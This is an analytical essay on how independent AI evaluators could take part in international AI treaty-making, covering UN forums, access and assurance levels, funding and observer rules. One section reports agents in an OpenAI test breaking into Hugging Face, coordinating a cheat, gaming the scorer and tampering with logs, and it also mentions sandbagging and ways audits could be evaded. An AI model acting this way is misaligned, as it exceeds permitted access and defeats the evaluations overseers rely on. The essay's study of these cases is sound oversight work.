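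The critics' last major complaint is that the Panel warns about developers testing their own systems but relies heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". The criticism is fair where a figure comes from a developer, but "developer-adjacent" is a loose label. The report's chart of benchmark scores, for example, uses data collected by Epoch AI, an outside research group. The Panel can also hardly avoid using developers' evidence while they hold most of what exists. It could mark more clearly which findings an outsider has checked.

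### The government institutes' network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a more technical forum that brings together institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not a member, but the United States is, despite rejecting the UN's bodies.

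Outsiders can attend some of the institutes' events. The 2025 meeting took place alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference in San Diego, which gave the institutes a chance to talk to academics and companies. In July 2026 the members met with industry leaders and civil society organisations in Seoul, again alongside a research conference. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the Seoul meeting but does not describe a procedure for applying to attend.

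The network finished its first guidance document, written for third-party evaluators, at about the same time. It explains how to define a test's purpose, choose a benchmark, and make results comparable by controlling the settings under which a model answers and how evaluators score it. It also gives advice on logs, debugging, and capability elicitation, which means working to get a model's best performance so that a test does not underestimate its abilities.

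Ten public bodies now treat outside testing as a profession that needs common methods, which is useful recognition for evaluators. However, AISI presents the guidance as an agreement between the institutes, so evaluators are not formally among its authors. If a future treaty adopts these methods as its testing standard, this small network's decisions will matter a great deal, and evaluators with better methods would have had reason to be in Seoul.

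### Writing the Safety Report

The closest evaluators have come to helping write an official text is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), including Charlotte Stix of the evaluator Apollo Research and others from universities and research groups such as Epoch AI.

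More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. About 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including the developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, reviewed a draft. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate", but had full discretion over the content.

Outsiders wrote the Safety Report and states commented on it, the reverse of what happened in the climate talks and in Strasbourg. The arrangement also gives evaluators an indirect route to the UN, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are Panel members.

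The drawbacks are that the report makes no policy recommendations and that nobody has a right to take part. Britain's AI Security Institute also provides part of the secretariat, so the process depends particularly on the British government's continued support.

### Summit invitations and the Paris Call

The summits that produced the Safety Report have no permanent rule on who can attend, and each host government decides whom to invite. Britain kept the Bletchley meeting small. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter complaining that the meeting marginalised the people AI would affect most, while leading AI companies attended.

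Preparations for the Paris summit of February 2025 were more mixed. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier describe a working group of 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations that met for seven months before the summit. Ten places are few for all of civil society, but the group started early.

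Companies have kept their position at these events. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) observe that corporate leaders now take part in the discussions, based on the meetings of summer 2026. They also report general agreement that the world needs independent evaluation beyond the government institutes.

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

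A company that signs alongside governments has a higher formal standing than any observer in the UN talks, and it can help define its own obligations. The words "where appropriate" let developers decide when an evaluator may test their systems. A negotiator for the evaluators would probably have tried to remove that phrase.

### Openness and agreed text

None of these bodies has produced anything binding, so comparing them cannot show whether states admit outsiders only when nothing binding is at stake. The Council of Europe's AI treaty fits that idea, because it is binding and states excluded outsiders from its drafting group, but it is only one case. The two UN negotiations on computer security are evidence against it. The cybercrime convention is binding and had the looser access rule, while the Global Mechanism works on recommendations and lets a single state block an applicant.

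Whether governments have to agree on wording better explains when outsiders are admitted. The Dialogue was open to them for two days of statements, but governments alone decide its "common understandings," even though these will not be law. The Strasbourg talks also closed to outsiders when governments had to agree on wording. The measurement network is an exception, since it negotiates no treaty text but its ten members still choose which outsiders to invite.

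The Dialogue's subject probably also made it easier for outsiders to gain admission. Resolution 79/325 excludes military AI, the kind of topic on which states are least willing to admit outsiders. If the Dialogue had covered autonomous weapons, a simple nomination letter might not have been enough for admission.

Outside groups also helped create this pattern. In 2025 the ICC supported non-binding outcomes because they would keep the Dialogue from "becoming drawn into negotiations over wording of text". The seven civil society groups also did not want governments to use it for negotiated outcomes, partly because other UN bodies already dealt with regulation. The Dialogue largely took the form they wanted, and a year later Aneja and Gupta complained that it lacked the authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. Both positions are reasonable, but it is hard for a forum to produce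 binding commitments without negotiation.

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He said countries need credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should use the Dialogue and the Panel to build cooperation, including common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

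Guterres cannot make states do any of this. The word "independent" could cover a UN inspectorate or a government institute as well as a nonprofit laboratory. If states take up the idea, they will probably give outsiders less access than in Geneva, because they will have to agree on wording and because he has raised the subject in the Security Council. The consultations under paragraph 8 will probably begin before his year is up. Evaluators who want a clause on independent testing would do well to send Williams and Cha their wording before a first draft exists.

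## What AI evaluators know, and what their independence rests on

A negotiator given an evaluator's draft clause on independent testing may reasonably ask what evaluators can find out that developers and governments cannot. An incident in July 2026 is part of the answer.

AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents had acted on their own to steal the test's solutions. The evaluator METR called for independent researchers to investigate serious incidents of this kind. OpenAI then let two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work on its premises for a total of six days.

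*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. METR concluded that the agents’ main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test, rather than stealing the answers.

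This difference matters to anyone writing a rule. A developer can stop agents from stealing answers by storing them more securely. If agents are trying to beat the scoring, the way the company trains them may be the cause, and the problem could return in an unrelated task. OpenAI itself had the records and might have reached the same conclusion, but outsiders would have had more reason to doubt it.

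METR has also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. A single developer cannot compare incidents across companies because it sees only its own systems. A government institute could if the companies cooperated, but other states might distrust its findings about a rival's companies. Independent evaluators have a milder version of this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets shared standards, are all in the United States or the United Kingdom, and that outsiders have done little testing of Chinese models.

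### Levels of model access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They combine these into three access levels (ALs) and match each to a standard in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Standard in the EU Code |
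| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1, "black-box" | Asking questions and reading the answers and written reasoning, including with filters off and in versions without safety training | The model's standing instructions, sensitive topics in its training data, its safeguards, and statements about internal tests | Best practice |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also training the model further on the evaluator's own data, and seeing the probabilities behind each word it produces | Also detailed methods for the internal tests | State of the art |
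| AL3, "white-box" | Also seeing and changing the model's internal activity | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More innovative methods |

The first two levels allow at least 20 business days and the third allows more.

The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety chapter may indicate what other countries will expect of developers. Companies that sign must have independent external evaluators test their most capable models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. The Code requires "appropriate" access but does not define it, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed their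 levels.

Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum, which may be too generous to developers. According to *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a company can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. On their own mapping, AL2 would then be the normal standard and AL1 an exception for low-risk models and minor updates. They acknowledge that the mapping is only an interpretation, and a regulator could read the Code differently.

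Practice has been well below either standard. Outside evaluators had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for about a week in 2025. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one that the public can use but not download.

### One safety claim, tested twice

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a beginner break into a company's network. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account asks the model for help in 100 different ways, and every attempt fails. If these attempts are independent and typical of what an attacker would try, the true success rate is probably below 3 percent (the upper 95 percent limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95 percent). But even at a success rate of 1 percent, an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

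A bigger problem is that the 100 failures have several possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, a filter may have blocked its answers, safety training may have made it refuse, or the evaluator may have prompted it poorly. The model may also have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Only a lack of skill supports the word "cannot". In the other cases, the result is a false negative, because the model has the dangerous capability and the test missed it.

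Now suppose the developer grants deep access, and the evaluator turns off the filters, uses a version without safety training, and succeeds 12 times out of 100. The claim is then false as worded, although the safeguards may work well. The evaluator can also train the model on examples of break-ins to bring out skills that questions did not reveal, and examine its internal activity for signs of sandbagging. Using the model's word probabilities, the evaluator can get a more precise estimate from the same number of attempts.

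Deep access leaves different errors possible. Customers do not get the version without safeguards, so anyone who took 12 percent as the public product's risk would overestimate it. The extra training may have given the model a new ability instead of revealing one it already had. The company might change the product the following week, or internally use a more dangerous model that the evaluator never saw. An attacker might also think of a method that the evaluator did not.

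### Levels of assurance

Some of these errors concern what else the company is doing, so studying one model more closely cannot fix them. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader can have in the auditor's conclusion. They are distinct from the access levels, which describe what a company has opened up.

| Level | Typical audit | Example of a conclusion | What it could still miss |
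| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months on one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | No evidence in three weeks that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
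| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several audit teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

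The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. The Hugging Face investigation is hard to place on the scale, because the investigators worked inside the company but had only six days and concentrated on one week of events.

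The paper calls AAL-4 "treaty-grade", referring to an agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards. In January 2026 it described AAL-4 as infeasible, but added that it might be ready in late 2027 if large investments began soon. AI negotiators did not yet have a tested monitoring system for a treaty between states that expect each other to cheat, whereas the nuclear test ban negotiators could copy one that seismologists had already tried out. A less demanding treaty, such as one requiring companies to follow their published safety policies, could start with AAL-1 or AAL-2.

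### Security risks and the developers' view

Companies have real reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, examines the risks of granting it. The researchers held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies. The study covers only closed models.

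It rates different kinds of access against risks such as theft of the model, tampering, stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after the work ends. It rates permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, and asking questions and seeing test results as the least, although a rival could still use a large number of answers to train a copy. Its suggested safeguards include computing environments that nothing can leave, accounts that expire automatically, staff vetting, and contracts that forbid using the answers to build a competing model.

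Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and there is little evidence that evaluators themselves have caused harm. Most of the study's examples involve company employees, competitors, criminals or ordinary contractors. The closest case is from February 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the whole model appeared on a public file-sharing network. But Meta had given the researchers the model itself, whereas evaluators can do much of their work on a developer's own servers. Google supported the study, which is some reason for caution, but the study's conclusions do not especially favour developers. The study recommends matching safeguards to each evaluation instead of imposing blanket restrictions.

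The study also calls for shared terms and adopts Charnock and colleagues' three access levels for this purpose. But it puts a model's raw written reasoning and standing instructions in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1, so a treaty clause requiring "AL1 access" would be ambiguous about whether evaluators could see them.

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, identified three uses for outside assessors: confirming a company's own tests, testing its claims by other methods, and supplying expertise or staff the company lacks. The Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones, and that assessors should receive only the minimum information they need. It argues that internal teams know their systems best, that few outsiders are qualified, and that repeating a company's tests is expensive and can expose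 its secrets. These are good reasons for keeping internal testing, but they do not show that companies should decide how much outside checking they get.

A treaty clause that required only "independent assessment" might let a company comply without any outside check. Under the third use, an outsider may help design a company's internal tests without checking any safety claim. The Forum also says that sufficiently independent internal staff can carry out some open-ended assessments, while *Frontier AI Auditing* says internal auditors alone are too close to the company.

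### Pressure on evaluators

Evaluation organisations get most of their money from philanthropy and from the developers they evaluate. Financial auditing has shown the danger of being paid by the company under review, most famously at Enron, whose auditor also earned millions from consulting for the company. Rules in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of its annual fees. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to stay below 15 percent, which is difficult when there are so few leading AI developers.

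An evaluator that refuses company money still depends on the company for access. Most developers participate voluntarily, so an evaluator may worry that a harsh report will lose it access to the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this as an implicit pressure and documents no case of an evaluator giving in to it, but softened findings would be hard to detect from outside. The EU Code makes it harder for signatories to go without an evaluator, but they still choose which one to appoint. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 should see more than visiting evaluators do, but they may depend more on the company.

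Companies often have some control over publication too. In beSpacific's copy of the Hugging Face report (2026), the investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is useful, but readers cannot check it, and OpenAI had defined which dates counted as part of the incident. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted AI investigators to have the access and editorial independence that American air crash investigators have. Ordinary evaluations are often less transparent, since developers usually negotiate a separate confidential contract for each one and sometimes do not name the evaluator.

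Staff movement is hard to avoid because the specialised organisations probably have only a few hundred full-time employees working on the most advanced AI. Many experts own shares in developers, and former employees may be unable to sell them quickly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also warns about evaluators who later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Cooling-off periods are the usual remedy, but long ones would exclude some of the people who understand these systems best. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who holds no shares in the company. This is closer to the ozone panel's approach than to the tobacco treaty's.

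### Other ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year at the spending levels they used. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

At the rough prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a $10 million contribution could pay for up to ten AAL-2 audits. If so, the shortage of qualified people would probably limit the number of audits before money did. The fund's weakness is that contributions are voluntary, so a company could stop paying after a bad report. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum would also convene the founding members and provide the first money, which would give developers considerable influence at the start.

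*Frontier AI Auditing* lists other possible payers:

- **Insurers** want accurate estimates because they pay for losses. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that systemic, global risks are hard to insure, and insurers have little reason to investigate harms that no policy covers.
- **Regulators** could run a funding pool and choose the auditors, which would make evaluators less dependent on companies but more dependent on a government. Other states might object to that in an international body.
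- **Business customers** in sectors such as health could pay, but they would probably care most about the products they use and less about models that a developer keeps for itself.
- **An industry-wide levy** would work like the pooled fund. If it were compulsory, companies could not withdraw.

The paper recommends none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. A compulsory levy with independent selection looks best for an evaluator that needs the trust of many states, but some authority would have to impose it. The evaluator would also need a right of access, since even a well-funded evaluator can be denied access.

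### What an evaluator could tell an international body

An evaluator can always explain its methods to delegates and share findings it has already published. What else it can share depends on contracts that outsiders rarely see. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the public a redacted or summarised report and giving the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network of government institutes, says that "independent oversight bodies" could also receive more sensitive details under suitable controls.

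A small technical committee with secure facilities might qualify, but a UN plenary would not, and there is no good reason to give every delegation working instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards. Export controls may also stop an evaluator from sharing some information with foreign nationals, even if the developer agrees.

Hurel and colleagues suggest contract terms that would require evaluators to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. The terms include no similar duty to inform an international body, so a contract would need to name that body in advance and specify what it may receive.

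Without revealing any secrets, an evaluator could tell negotiators which version of a model it tested, for how long, what access the company refused, how confident it is in its findings, and whether redactions affect its conclusions. METR has already done something similar by reading an unredacted safety document and commenting publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. A contract that let the evaluator disclose at least these details would help negotiators judge how far to rely on a finding.

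### Harms that model tests miss

Even an evaluator with full access and secure funding might miss harms that people experience outside the laboratory. Outside assessments that use developers' non-public information concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception by the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* would add harms such as emotional dependence on AI and encouragement of self-harm. But it leaves out broad social changes, such as people losing skills or the economy transforming, because it focuses on harms directly linked to what a company does or fails to do.

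The paper compared its risk categories with the 300 most recent cases in the AI Incident Database. The categories covered every case that involved the most advanced general-purpose systems and caused very significant harm. This is a reasonable check for an audit of a leading developer, but it is weak evidence that the categories cover what matters to the public. A harm enters a database only if someone notices and reports it, and a person who loses a benefit may never find out that software was involved.

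The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what affected people can add to a technical evaluation. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a risk-scoring system that took nationality into account. An engineer with full access to the system could have found that factor, but would not have learned from the software that officials demanded full repayment over small mistakes or that families fell into severe debt. Parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament brought this to light, and the government resigned in January 2021.

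The system was much simpler than the models that METR tests, but officials could use an advanced model in the same way. Families' accounts can show what happened to them and which appeals failed. The accounts are less useful for estimating how often a system makes mistakes or for separating the software's errors from the officials' decisions. Both tasks may require access to the system and its records.

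## Possible places for evaluators, tested against the record

If negotiators want both evaluators' test results and affected families' accounts, states have six main ways to bring in the people who have them. They could admit organisations as observers unless a state objects, as in the UN's cyber talks. They could admit observers under published criteria, require written reasons for objections, and let a vote overrule them. They could appoint experts to a technical panel, keep a roster of experts to brief delegates, or put evaluators on national delegations. An international secretariat or inspectorate could also hire evaluators for particular jobs.

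The ideas about observers, briefers and delegations come mostly from the cyber talks, while people writing about AI treaties have concentrated on panels and inspectorates. The table compares the designs using the same questions for each. Where no AI body uses a design yet, the answers come from the closest existing case.

| Design | Can one state block an evaluator? | Does advice arrive before states settle the text? | Who pays? | Can the evaluator share secrets? | Do poorer states benefit? |
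| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observer, non-objection rule | Yes | In writing and in plenary, but not in the drafting group | The evaluator | No | Only if the experts they need get in |
| Observer, criteria and a vote | No, but a majority can | In writing and in plenary, but not in the drafting group | The evaluator | No | Yes, and they would hold most of the votes |
| Appointed panel | Not on the UN's AI panel; on the ozone panel, the expert's own government can | Yes, if the panel reports before drafting starts | The UN and donors | Some, in closed meetings | Yes, through seats and free reports |
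| Roster of briefers | States disagree | Yes, if the briefing comes before the drafting | Not settled | No | Yes, especially if they can join online |
| Seat on a delegation | No other state can | Yes, possibly inside the drafting group | The government or a donor | Only with that government | Only if somebody pays for the expert |
| Commissioned evaluator | Not the hiring, but a state can refuse to let inspectors in | Yes for early studies, no for inspections | Member states or the inspected companies | Yes, under contract | Yes, if they see the results |

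### Observers

A non-objection rule could reach AI talks without anyone campaigning for it. According to UNODA, states agreed that the cyber rule would not set a precedent for other UN processes, but diplomats like to reuse language they have already accepted. Cuba's delegate defended the rule in July 2026.

If states exempt groups with consultative status from a veto, an evaluator might avoid one by obtaining that status first, but this can take years. *NGOs call for fairer ECOSOC accreditation process* (VNGOC, 2026) describes a March letter in which the Vienna NGO Committee on Drugs (VNGOC) and 125 other organisations asked the UN for quicker, fairer and more transparent decisions.

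Different supporters of access have proposed different parts of a better rule. The youth constituency's speaker demanded "transparent, criteria-based accreditation practices" at the July session, according to the United Nations transcript. A statement on the website of ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on cybersecurity, called for reasons that are "mandatory rather than voluntary, and specific rather than general", and for a deadline for telling applicants the outcome, because an applicant that hears too late can miss the meeting. Canada and Chile had proposed the remaining part, a majority vote, in 2025.

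Demands about AI bodies have been vaguer. The Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) covers a session held in Geneva just after the first Global Dialogue. Participants in the session wanted to know how the organisers select contributors and use their submissions.

Better criteria would not cover anyone's travel costs. For the cyber talks, UNODA (2026) offered travel money only to government officials based in their capitals, with priority for the poorest, landlocked and small island states. A testing laboratory in one of those states would not qualify. There may also be few such laboratories. Adan and colleagues cite research that found people from the Global South consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's social impact.

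### Panels and briefers

Diplomats, UN officials, companies and civil society groups discussed the UN's AI panel in New York in February 2026. The United Nations Foundation's summary of the meeting, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), records the view that the panel's credibility depends on "insulation from political and commercial pressures". It also recommends a small writing team with structured outside input, and notes calls for more standardised safety evaluations.

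The existing panel covers all of AI, so states that want help with testing rules might prefer a narrower committee of evaluators, like the ozone panel's committees. Such a committee could start from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the guidance from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. But it covers only tests that a computer can score, and it leaves out red-teaming, most of the problems specific to testing AI agents, and the interpretation of results. A treaty committee would need to deal with all three.

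If the committee copied the UN panel's limit of two members per nationality, Americans and Britons could hold at most four of its 40 seats. The limit would spread seats more fairly, but because the best-known evaluators are based in the United States and Britain, it could leave the committee short of people who have tested the leading models from the inside.

A roster is more flexible because organisers can choose a different expert for each subject. Briefers will speak in the cyber talks' thematic groups, which EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* describes as apparently the first real attempt to build outside expertise into the body's structure. According to EEAS, the EU wants the briefers to answer delegates' questions, which could be much more useful than a four-minute statement. Kiribati told the July session that online participation is "the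 difference between contributing and being absent" for a delegation based so far from New York.

However, Germany noted that states still had to specify how they would select experts from the pool. The organisers of the AI Dialogue faced a similar choice when they invited governments and outsiders to co-lead its four thematic sessions. They received 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations for what turned out to be eight places, according to a letter from the co-chairs (United Nations (2026)). Most candidates were bound to be rejected, so an evaluator could be kept out without any state using a veto. Global Partners Digital's joint statement asks for a transparent way of nominating and selecting cyber briefers, and an AI roster would need one too.

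### Delegations

Hakmeh and Kaspar urge governments to "open their own delegations to independent participation" when other states have shut experts out. The cyber talks already offer poorer countries a working example, a donor-funded fellowship that brings women from developing countries to the talks. Mauritius thanked the donors for it in July. A similar fellowship could put AI evaluators on small delegations, although the donor would have some influence over which evaluators advise which delegations.

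Many governments could use evaluators' help. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provided for self-assessment, while only 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offered a choice and so fall into both groups. Tests of whether people can stop or override an AI system appeared only four times, in Australia and India. Participants at the Global Network Initiative's session wanted to require developers to keep their systems controllable in this way. A delegate negotiating such a clause would find very few national rules to copy, and an evaluator sitting beside the delegate could explain which tests exist and what they miss.

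### Commissioned evaluators

Most proposals written specifically for AI treaties belong here. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several. The campaign group PauseAI wants an "international AI safety agency". Miotti and Wasil propose a UN treaty that would create "an international organization for monitoring, enforcement, and research". Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify that states meet its standards. Under their proposal, certified states must restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

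Such an agency could employ its own inspectors, so these proposals do not guarantee outside evaluators any work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would allow them, since its verifier "could be a government body or a third party". The verifier would periodically check whether permitted activities account for all large-scale AI computing. The paper separates this job from enforcement and compares it with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which refers most apparent violations to states.

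The climate convention's carbon market shows how an international body can approve private auditors. UNFCCC applies a published accreditation standard to organisations seeking to audit emissions projects. UNFCCC's *A6.4 AE Global Stakeholder Consultation Form* gives states, accredited observers and other interested parties 30 days to comment on an applicant. A hostile government can submit evidence, but its comment alone cannot block accreditation. Under the convention's previous carbon market, the supervising board suspended several large auditors whose work it found deficient. But project owners chose and paid those auditors, which created a conflict of interest that an AI inspectorate could avoid by hiring evaluators itself.

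An international body could also rely on national licences for evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe a bill before the US Congress under which evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department would assess large developers every six months. Relying on national licences would save the body work, but a government could then refuse them to critical evaluators or grant them to friendly ones.

Commissioning is the best design for protecting secrets, because a contract can specify who sees what. Its weakness is that evaluators depend on the inspectors having access. The IAEA, for example, reviews operating safety at nuclear plants only when the host country asks. Evaluators may also need legal protection. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour". A treaty could require its parties to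 provide one, at least for evaluators working for the inspectorate.

The inspectorate would also have to ask questions that evaluators can answer. In 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute warned that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Kalkar and colleagues want a finding to cover only the version, use and conditions that the evaluator examined, with a new review when the model changes. An inspectorate could defend the claim that a particular version passed particular tests, but not the claim that a company's AI is safe.

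### Recounting the 2026 cyber round

The two kinds of observer status differ mainly in how easily states can exclude an applicant. The 2026 cyber round gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Between them, eight states objected to 50 of the 92 applicants, and Russia objected to 43 of those 50.

If exclusion had required objections from two states, the number of applicants admitted would have been between 42, if every blocked applicant drew at least two objections, and all 92, if none did. Possibly none did, because the seven other states could each have objected to a different one of the seven applicants that Russia accepted. The July statements do not show how many applicants drew more than one objection, but the chair's letter of 1 June, which is on the UN's website, should.

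The youth speaker's figure of more than 60 may narrow the range. If it refers to individual objections and the true number was between 61 and 69, then 11 to 19 objections remain after each of the 50 applicants has received one. At most 19 applicants would have received a second objection, and at least two would have, because one applicant can receive at most seven more. The rule would then have admitted between 73 and 90 organisations.

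Under a majority vote, the number of applicants admitted could also have been anywhere from 42 to 92, but the United Nations transcript suggests how states might have voted. Fifty states, including the 37 behind the EU's statement, criticised the objections or aligned themselves with a statement that did. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Nicaragua defended the veto or the way states had used it. If only these 55 states had voted, and voted as they spoke, they would have admitted all 43 applicants that Russia had blocked, bringing the total to 85. They would probably have rejected Positive Technologies, the company to which the EU objected. The result for the other six blocked applicants is uncertain, so the total would have been between 85 and 91.

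| Rule | Organisations admitted, out of 92 |
| --- | --- |
| One objection excludes (actual result) | 42 |
| Two objections exclude | 42 to 92 |
| Two objections exclude, if states made 61 to 69 objections in all | 73 to 90 |
| Majority vote | 42 to 92 |
| Majority vote, if only the 55 states above vote, as they spoke | 85 to 91 |

The last estimate is optimistic about turnout, since the UN has 193 members and most said nothing on the subject. Some would abstain to avoid offending a powerful neighbour.

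States would also adapt to a two-objection rule by coordinating their objections. Russia and seven partners made a joint statement on another procedural question in July. If one of those partners had copied Russia's list of objections, the rule would have admitted at most 49 organisations. The rule could also favour the EU if an objection on behalf of its 27 members counted as 27 objections rather than one. A majority vote is harder to defeat through coordination, but it can still exclude unpopular groups, as the Committee on NGOs' vote against two accredited groups in January 2026 showed.

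### Four organisations try each route

The table covers four imaginary applicants: a nonprofit evaluator that is funded by foundation grants and has no voting members, a company that developers pay to test their models, a university laboratory with a research grant from a developer, and a rights organisation with members and foundation money. The result under published criteria depends on which criteria states choose, so the table includes three versions of the criteria.

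| Route | Nonprofit evaluator | For-profit evaluator | University group | Rights organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-objection rule, as in the cyber talks | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible through its university | Eligible, but an obvious target for objections |
| Criteria like ECOSOC's | Possible after two years, if the Committee accepts its funding and structure | Not eligible | Unlikely without its own constitution and officers | Eligible, but may wait for years |
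| Criteria like the tobacco treaty's | Eligible | Excluded by its clients | Excluded by its grant | Eligible |
| Criteria like California's for verifiers | Eligible if it documents its methods | Eligible if it can show independence | Eligible if it can show independence | Not eligible unless it also tests AI |
| Appointed panel | A staff member can serve | A staff member can serve but steps aside on clients' systems | A researcher can serve but steps aside on the donor's systems | A staff member can serve, if the panel wants expertise on social effects |
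| Roster of briefers | Needs a nomination, and perhaps accreditation | Needs a nomination, and perhaps accreditation | Needs a nomination, and perhaps accreditation | Needs a nomination, and perhaps accreditation |
| Seat on a delegation | Needs a willing government | Needs a willing government | Needs a willing government | Needs a willing government, probably not one it criticises |
| Commissioned work | Eligible | Eligible, except for work on its clients | Eligible through a university contract | Better suited to studying effects than testing models |

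The cyber rule is the least strict about legal form. IMQ Intuity, an Italian company that simulates cyberattacks, spoke at the July session, as did the Moscow university MGIMO. The rights group Access Now also spoke and raised the security of AI, according to CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026).

ECOSOC's criteria seem to suit evaluators worst, because they favour organisations that their members fund and control. A for-profit evaluator could try to join a nonprofit association and speak through it, as companies do through the International Chamber of Commerce. The university laboratory could ask its university to apply, but a public university might be ineligible under the rule against organisations that a government established.

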